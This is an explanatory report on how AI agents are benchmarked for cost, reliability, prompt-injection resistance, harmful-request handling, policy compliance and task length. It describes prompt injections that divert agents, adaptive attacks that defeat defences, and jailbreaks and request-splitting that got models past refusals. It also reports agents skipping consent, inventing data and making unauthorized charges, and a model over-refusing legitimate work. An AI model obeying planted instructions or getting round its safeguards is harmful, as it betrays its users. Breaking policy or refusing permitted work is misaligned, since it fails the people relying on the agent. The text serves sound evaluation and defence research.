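A leaderboard that ranks only by success rate can put a very expensive agent above a much cheaper one that is almost as good, because agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. On HAL's airline page, o4-mini High solved 56% of the tasks for $11, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% for $180. Scaffolds can also differ in cost without differing much in success. Vats and Golev found that some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

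Kapoor and colleagues use a Pareto frontier to compare agents on both cost and success. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, does better for the same money. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. But prices change quickly. For example, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. When the team counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three benchmarks.

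One of HAL's examples overstates what is known about the effect of the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, GPT-5 cost $171 to run with a scaffold called SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with another scaffold, Browser-Use, and scored within two points of GPT-5. Kapoor and colleagues present the difference in cost as an effect of the scaffold, but the model changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 cost more per token than GPT-5, so part of the ninefold difference would have remained even if both models had used the same scaffold.

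More reasoning didn't reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher reasoning setting gave the same or a lower success rate. But for Anthropic's models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not hold for much larger token limits.

Step limits differ widely. HAL's general scaffold allows 200 steps, but its web agent had only 20 on AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web searches. In one task, Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house sold on Prince Edward Island within a certain period. By step 20, it had found a likely house but couldn't confirm the sale date, so it explained what was missing. The grader treated this as a wrong answer instead of a decision not to answer. More steps might have helped, or the agent might have kept searching without success. HAL didn't test different limits with everything else fixed, so its results don't show how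 much the limit affects the ranking.

Some failures have nothing to do with the agent. On CORE-Bench Hard, 40% of failed runs hit an obstacle in the scaffold or environment, such as a software package that would not install, compared with 11% of successful runs. Outside companies also caused problems. One replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the change came from different models.

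### How much of a score is chance

HAL ran most of its agents only once because of the cost. If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 70% on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. On 500 tasks it is about 2 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 57% to 83% with 50 tasks and from 66% to 74% with 500, which is about a third as wide.

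The best six results on HAL's airline page range from 52% to 56%, or from 26 to 28 solved tasks. Each comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 7 points, so their order is almost meaningless. The page also lists o4-mini High twice, at 56% and 18%. Chance can't explain that gap, which is more than four times its standard error. The two entries probably used different scaffolds.

Comparing two agents adds the uncertainty of both. If two agents score around 70% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of their difference is about 2.9 points. Agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. If *b* tasks are solved only by the first agent and *c* only by the second, the standard error of the difference is

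SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Suppose two agents score 72% and 68% on the same 500 tasks. The first solves 40 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 20 that the first fails. The first agent's 4-point lead then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is probably real. With only the overall scores, a reader would have to use the larger standard error of 2.9 points and couldn't draw that conclusion. Publishing the result for each task therefore makes a benchmark more useful without requiring more test runs.

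These formulas assume the tasks are independent, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates. If all tasks from a template succeeded or failed together, the standard error for a score of 70% would be 3.0 points instead of 1.6. The true standard error is probably between the two. AppWorld has the same problem because each scenario has three tasks.

Repeating each task helps less than adding new ones. With *K* attempts at each task, the standard error becomes

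SE = √([σ² + (*p*(1 − *p*) − σ²)/*K*]/*n*)

where σ² measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. More attempts reduce only the second term. If *p* is 70% and σ² is 0.1, five attempts at each of 50 tasks give a standard error of 4.9 points, while one attempt at each of 250 different tasks gives 2.9. Repeated attempts are still necessary for measuring consistency.

Adding tasks to a benchmark can't remove the effect of the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves even when its overall score stays about the same. A very large benchmark that uses a single scaffold could therefore give a precise ranking that doesn't hold with another scaffold.

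### Measuring reliability separately

The HAL team has stopped adding new models to its original leaderboard so it can focus on reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, giving each model five attempts at every task.

Their measure of outcome consistency for one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. In five attempts, five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This separates consistency from ability, but makes the measure useful only alongside the success rate.

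To test robustness, the team reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail with 20% probability. Most models performed well despite the failures and the new formats. Rewording caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how much it affected them.

The team also asked agents how confident they were after each task. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. Agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

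Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much more. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. This is good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't automatically make a model more consistent. However, Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a scaffold that checks its results or retries failed steps might lead to different findings.

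### What the five leave out

The original versions of the five benchmarks don't test whether an agent can resist being hijacked. The product reviews in WebArena and the emails in AppWorld contain no instructions planted by an attacker. Customers in τ-bench sometimes ask for things the policy forbids, such as some refunds or flight changes, but they don't try to take control of the agent. Rabanser and colleagues also left attacks out of their tests, so a high robustness score means only that an agent copes with ordinary faults and rewordings.

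The requests are harmless too. An agent may have to refuse one because a ticket is non-refundable or a phone number doesn't exist, but never because the user wants help with a crime. An agent that would comply with any harmful request could therefore still get a high score.

Most of the tasks are also short. People took less than two minutes on average to complete a WebArena task, and only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer more than an hour. Agents don't have to manage a project over several days, remember decisions from last week or adapt to changing requirements.

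Even within these short tasks, a check of the final state can miss broken rules, such as an airline agent's failure to confirm the customer's identity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the entire trajectory, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task. In their τ-bench tests, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the whole conversation and look for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and attempts to get around the policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation, and the newest models had the fewest violations overall. The team lists as a limitation that the model judge can make mistakes.

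A pass-or-fail grade also treats all failures alike. In one run that Kapoor and colleagues examined, a customer had a budget of $1,000, and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. An agent that booked nothing would also have scored zero. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, most of an agent's failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity and keep the result out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

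## Tests with attackers, harmful requests and safety rules

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and customer records. The agent might follow instructions in an email from a stranger. It might comply if an employee asks it to threaten a customer. Or it might do a legitimate job, such as deleting an old record, without getting the confirmation the company requires. Researchers test these risks separately because a model that refuses to threaten a customer may still obey a stranger's email.

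### AgentDojo and planted instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert the agent from its user's request. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to measure how well agents resist such attacks. It has four simulated workplaces, each with ordinary user tasks and attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace.

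| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack, a team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to email them a security code. The planted text goes somewhere an outsider can write to and the agent has to read, such as the description of a calendar event. Afterwards, one program checks whether the agent answered the user, and another checks whether it emailed the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

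The benchmark has three scores:

- **Usefulness without attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- **Usefulness under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- **Attack success** is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent that does nothing has an attack success of zero, so that score is only meaningful alongside the other two. Weak agents can also look safer than they are. If *d* is the chance that planted text diverts the agent and *c* is the chance that a diverted agent manages to do what the attacker wants, then

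attack success = *d* × *c*

The table compares three invented agents, on the assumption that a diverted agent never completes the user's task.

| Agent | *d* | *c* | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak and easily diverted | 60% | 20% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Capable and rarely diverted | 15% | 80% | 80% | 68% | 12% |

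The weak agent and the capable one have the same attack success, but the weak one is diverted by the planted text four times as often. If its developer improves its skills without making it harder to divert, attacks on it will succeed more often. Researchers can estimate *c* by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo also does this.

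In the 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of usefulness under attack. One generic message, used for every pair, achieved the attacker's goal against GPT-4o in up to 47.7% of cases. The rate was 92% in the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. One travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details, failed every time. GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

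### What a defence costs

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested defences on GPT-4o. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it found suspicious text reduced attack success to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Another defence made the agent choose its tools before reading any untrusted data. An agent asked to summarize emails would select only the tool for reading them, so planted text could not make it send one. This defence reduced attack success to 7.5%.

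Choosing tools in advance can't block every attack, because in 17% of the pairs the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The agent also can't always know which tools it will need. If a user asks it to deal with whatever is in the latest email, it has to read the email before it can choose them.

Several of the defences made GPT-4o more useful when there was no attack, perhaps because they drew its attention back to the user's request. But every defended agent lost 15% to 20% of its usefulness under attack. This loss matters even when the attacker's goal fails, so *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent detects the planted text but doesn't complete the user's task.

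An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in its data, because a user may ask it to install a program by following the instructions on the program's web page. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows, includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An agent that treats all such text as hostile will resist the benchmark's attacks but fail tasks that depend on those instructions.

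### WASP and attacks through working websites

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue in *WASP* that many earlier tests for web agents gave the attacker too much power or covered only single steps. Their own test uses the GitLab and forum sites from an extension of WebArena, where the attacker can write a post, a comment or a GitLab issue but can't redesign the page or change what other people wrote.

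The attacker has 12 goals on GitLab and nine on the forum, such as making the user's profile public or posting a harmful comment in the user's name. The user's own request is simple, such as commenting on an issue. Later papers count either 84 or 168 test cases, probably because they include different numbers of attack formats.

WASP reports separately how often an attack diverts an agent and how often the agent finishes the attacker's task. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) calls these intermediate and end-to-end attack success. In the original experiments, agents were often diverted but finished the attacker's task much less often, largely because they lacked the skill. The range of 16% to 86% that *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites for WASP therefore appears to be the rate of diversion, not of completed attacks.

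One of WASP's user tasks has a flaw in task validity. The task asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, saying that the team is working on it, and the planted text is in the issue's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post this comment without reading the description, and so may avoid the attack. In a stricter version, the right comment depends on whether the issue mentions critical data loss, so the agent has to read the description.

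WASP's attacks are also no longer strong enough to test new defences. By December 2025, *ceLLMate* (2025) described them as fixed attacks with low end-to-end success, limited to two websites. Stopping all of them is therefore weaker evidence of security than it sounds. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that a defence called PRUDENTIA stopped every WASP attack, completed more of the users' tasks than an undefended agent and never had to ask a person for help. This is a good counterexample to the idea that security must make an agent less useful, but the user tasks involved only comments and votes.

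### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The main objection to tests like these is that real attackers can try a different message when a defence blocks the first. A developer can also tune a defence to a public set of attacks, much as a model can be trained on public test questions. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Choosing the best of four messages for each pair of user task and attacker goal raised attack success by about 10 percentage points.

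An adaptive attacker queries the defended agent, sees how it responds and revises the planted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences against such attacks on AgentDojo. One marks parts of the text to separate trusted from untrusted content, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both defences with an automated search for better attacks. Human attackers also found hundreds of successful attacks.

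This is strong evidence that a low score under fixed attacks can be almost worthless. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites adaptive attacks that also got past other defences, 12 in one set of experiments and all eight in another.

*MUZZLE* (2026) compares WASP's fixed attacks on web agents with attacks that software discovered. The discovered attacks achieved the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, and the fixed ones did so in 20%. The comparison covers only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection of goals.

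A real attacker may not be able to query a company's agent hundreds of times unnoticed, but can practise on another agent and use the result on the company's, a case that *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests separately. This weakens the objection that adaptive tests are too pessimistic because they allow so many queries. There is a better case for limiting what the attacker can change. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) gives its attackers only the access that a seller or reviewer has on a shopping site, and argues that tests exaggerate the risk when they let the attacker rewrite the agent's prompt or add new parts to a page.

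Adaptive tests are also hard to compare, because the result depends on how good the attacker is and how long it keeps trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. A robustness figure is therefore incomplete without the attacker's query budget. Earlier adaptive attacks often lack code that other researchers can run, so they can't easily be used as a common standard.

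*ceLLMate* avoids the search for the strongest attack by assuming that the agent has already been hijacked. It is a browser sandbox that limits what an agent can do on a site, whatever the model decides. To test it, the researchers had a script carry out the attacker's goal directly and checked whether the sandbox blocked it. The script acted as a fully hijacked agent, so a cleverer attack message would not have made the test harder. But the case study covered only actions that the sandbox's policy explicitly prohibited, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker needs only actions that the user's task also requires.

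### Attack rates in 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. These rates are equivalent to pass@*k* for the attacker, who needs only one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

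If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 was only 63%, so Claude must have resisted some attacks consistently while being vulnerable to others. A company would want to know which ones, because that average could include some tasks on which attacks almost always succeed.

By July 2026, attacks succeeded much less often against some models. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes most of the figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Opus 4.8 figure.

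| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These figures shouldn't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to measure progress, because the test may have changed. Anthropic mentions a new injection benchmark in its system card for Sonnet 5. The differences within the table are large. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5.

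In Anthropic's test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, and attackers will look for cases that Anthropic didn't include. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in its own software, so the model may not be as secure in another company's scaffold.

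Comparisons between developers are even harder. In March 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included injection scores but didn't break them down by type of agent or number of attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving attack rates. In June, VentureBeat found that the developers were still using different tests.

Few experts expect prompt injection to be fully solved. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be, and Schneier on Security calls general prevention impossible, though specific attacks are getting easier to block. Companies that use agents therefore still benefit from limiting what a hijacked agent can do, even with the most resistant model.

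### AgentHarm and the user who asks for harm

*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), tests how agents respond when the user wants to cause harm, unlike an injection test, where the user is honest and the attacker is someone else. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute led the benchmark's development.

The benchmark has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each has four versions, for a total of 440 tasks, because the request can be detailed or open-ended and can come with or without a hint about which tool to use first. The tools are imitations, so the agent can't cause real harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport.

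The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completes. In the passport task, the grader checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for a passport. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email is on topic. Another judge records whether the agent refused. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which tests whether the agent can do that kind of work.

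A low harm score can mean that an agent refuses or that it isn't capable. If *r* is the refusal rate and *s* is the average score on the tasks it doesn't refuse, then

harm score ≈ (1 − *r*) × *s*

An agent that refuses 75% of harmful requests and scores 80% on the rest has the same harm score, 20%, as an agent that refuses none and scores 20% on all of them. The second agent will become more harmful if its developer makes it more capable.

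The table shows results from 2024, in percent. The team tested every model with the same jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Model | Harm score | Refusals | Harm score with jailbreak | Refusals with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 80.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 78.5 | 56.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 85.2 | 68.7 | 16.7 |

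With the jailbreak, Gemini refused less often than Claude but also did less harm, evidently because it completed less of each task. The jailbreak didn't noticeably reduce Claude's abilities. On the requests it no longer refused, Claude scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless tasks.

Small changes to the prompt can also make the same model look much safer or more dangerous. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's harm score without a jailbreak fell from 48.4% to 16.6%. The tasks are fairly easy and use imitation tools, so a high score shows that an agent will help with a crime but doesn't show that it could carry out a serious one.

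### SafeArena and matched pairs of web tasks

Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) built *SafeArena* to test how agents handle harmful requests on four of WebArena's sites. It has 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a safe one that needs similar skills. An agent might be asked to send a shop owner either a blackmail message or a thank-you note through the same contact form.

Tur and colleagues sort attempts at harmful tasks into four levels: immediate refusal, refusal after starting, a failed attempt and completion. In a human review of attempts at 150 of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% immediately, refused another 45.1% after starting and completed 6.2%. Qwen2-VL refused 0.7% and completed 22.2%. Checking only the first reply would have missed most of Claude's refusals.

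To separate safety from ability, Tur and colleagues also calculate a normalized safety score. It considers only the pairs in which the agent completed the safe task:

normalized safety = 1 − (pairs with both tasks completed) / (pairs with the safe task completed)

An agent that completes 100 safe tasks and the harmful counterparts of 30 of them scores 70%. If an agent completes no tasks, its score is undefined because the denominator is zero.

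The formula doesn't fully separate refusal from failure, though. Qwen2-VL scored 21.5% while refusing almost nothing, so nearly all of that score must come from failed attempts at harmful tasks. Llama 3.2 scored 34.0% and GPT-4o scored 31.7%, although GPT-4o refused almost three times as often. Llama's score probably comes more from failed attempts than from refusals. Readers therefore need the refusal rate alongside the normalized score.

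The paper gives two figures for the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o completed, 34.7% in the abstract and 22.8% in the conclusion. The lower figure is exactly 57 of 250 tasks. The higher one doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 250, but it matches 52 of 150, so it probably covers only the tasks written entirely by people and is based on the model judge's verdicts.

Refusing is also easier in both benchmarks than in real use, because the harmful intent is obvious. A request to delete all of one person's forum posts could be harassment or a moderator's response to it, and the agent would have to investigate to find out. Splitting a request into innocent-looking steps can also hide the intent. A tester got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to complete all 49 tasks that it had refused, with an average of 1.26 attempts per task.

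Newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but they sometimes refuse acceptable ones too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### ST-WebAgentBench and completion under policy

Even with an honest user and no attacker, an agent can complete a task in an unacceptable way. τ-bench tests some of this with cooperative customers, but a broken rule often doesn't show up in the benchmark's final database. *ST-WebAgentBench*, by Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) at IBM, attaches explicit rules to web tasks and checks the agent's actions against them.

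The current version has 375 tasks on GitLab, WebArena's shop administration site and SuiteCRM, which companies use to manage customer records. The tasks come with 3,057 rules in total. Some require the agent to ask before an irreversible action, some restrict which pages it may open, and others forbid it from inventing missing data or revealing private information. Company rules take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the task. If the company requires private repositories and the user asks for a public one, the agent has to make it private.

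The agent sees the rules at every step. The main score, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any of them:

CuP = (1/*T*) Σ *C*ₜ × 1[*V*ₜ = 0]

*T* is the number of tasks, *C*ₜ is 1 if the agent completed task *t* and 0 otherwise, and *V*ₜ is the number of violations in that task. The expression in square brackets equals 1 when true and 0 when false. An agent that deletes the right customer record without asking for confirmation gets a 1 for completion and a 0 for completion under policy.

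Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all based on GPT-4o. They counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Share of completed tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 62% |

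On average, 38% of completed tasks involved at least one violation. WebVoyager has the best share in the last column, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely got far enough for the rules to matter. In about 70% of all violations, the agent failed to ask for consent or departed from the instructions, for example by making up information.

Counting the best of three attempts is generous for a safety test, because a company would face the consequences of a violation in any of them. When Levy and colleagues required every attempt to succeed without a violation, the best agent's score fell to 5%.

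Agents also scored lower on tasks with more rules. Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack reliable ways to handle several rules at once. But the result doesn't show that the extra rules confused the agents, because small risks of breaking each rule add up and could cause a fall of this size even if agents handled each rule equally well. With plain completion at about 24%, a score of 18.2% means that agents obeyed a single rule in about 75% of completed tasks. If they obeyed each of five rules independently at that rate, only 24% of completed tasks (0.75⁵) would be free of violations, and the score would be about 6%.

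The benchmark's grader compares an agent's request for consent with a required message. It allows some variation, but could still reject a polite request that is worded unusually. The simulated user always consents, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would respect a refusal. GPT-4o is long out of date, and Levy and colleagues did not test any commercial computer-use agents. In the τ-bench tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models had the fewest violations, so current agents would probably do better on this benchmark too.

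## Tests with tasks that take people hours or days

The longer an agent can work without a person checking it, the more it can get done, or get wrong, before anyone notices. To judge risk, developers and safety institutes therefore want to know how long a task has to be before an agent usually fails. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of OpenAI's coding models, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, both for the danger that AI automates AI research and for the danger that a model copies itself and runs outside human control.

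### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Its chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps, while a second agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step reaches that point after 693. On a ten-step task, their success rates would be much closer, at 90% and 99%.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes a similar weakness in real agents, which often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. But real agents can also notice their mistakes. If the first agent still errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps end in an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*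 (2025), attributes models' progress on long tasks mainly to their being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Recovering from a mistake is harder when later steps build on it. Dong and colleagues note that in desktop work, one application often uses what another has produced. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet can end up in a chart, a presentation and an email to a client, and the agent then has to correct all of them. When they audited failed attempts for the earliest mistake that made each one fail, poor planning and failures to check results were more common than errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong button. Some agents had a workable plan but kept repeating an action that had no effect.

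### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task has to be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could divide the problems among themselves.

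METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at the number:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt over 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take two and eight hours and a third gives up, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours.
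2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program grades the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented agent with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1, the curve gives these chances of success:

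| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. METR uses the logarithm of task length because the ratio between two lengths matters more than the difference. An extra hour makes a 15-minute task five times as long but a 16-hour task only about 6% longer.

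An agent's chance of success can vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always solved could rely on it for much longer tasks than a company whose work resembles the ones it never solved.

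### From minutes to days

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The first three come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the others from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
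| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. The intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion from this one comparison, but it shows why a company that wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the 80% figure first.

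The table also shows that the simple model of compounding errors doesn't fit. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would always be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is ten. Agents fail more short tasks and solve more long ones than the model predicts, probably because some tasks suit them much better than others and because they can recover from mistakes.

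METR's original paper found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. However, the new estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

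In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, so it should barely affect a trend that spans many doublings.

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing power spent on models. The latest figures, from November 2026, show no slowdown yet. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

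Progress has also been faster than at least one METR researcher expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, she considered her forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and tasks that it can't. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit on its abilities. The first published interval for its horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

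Cotra says the results are also noisy because METR often has only a guess at how long the longest tasks take people. Measuring this would mean paying several experts to spend a week on the same task, which is expensive, and some of them would fail. If a task's stated length is 20 hours but it really takes ten, solving it makes a model's horizon look much longer than it is. Because there are only a few tasks of this length, one such error can noticeably change the result.

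When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR could not say how much longer it was.

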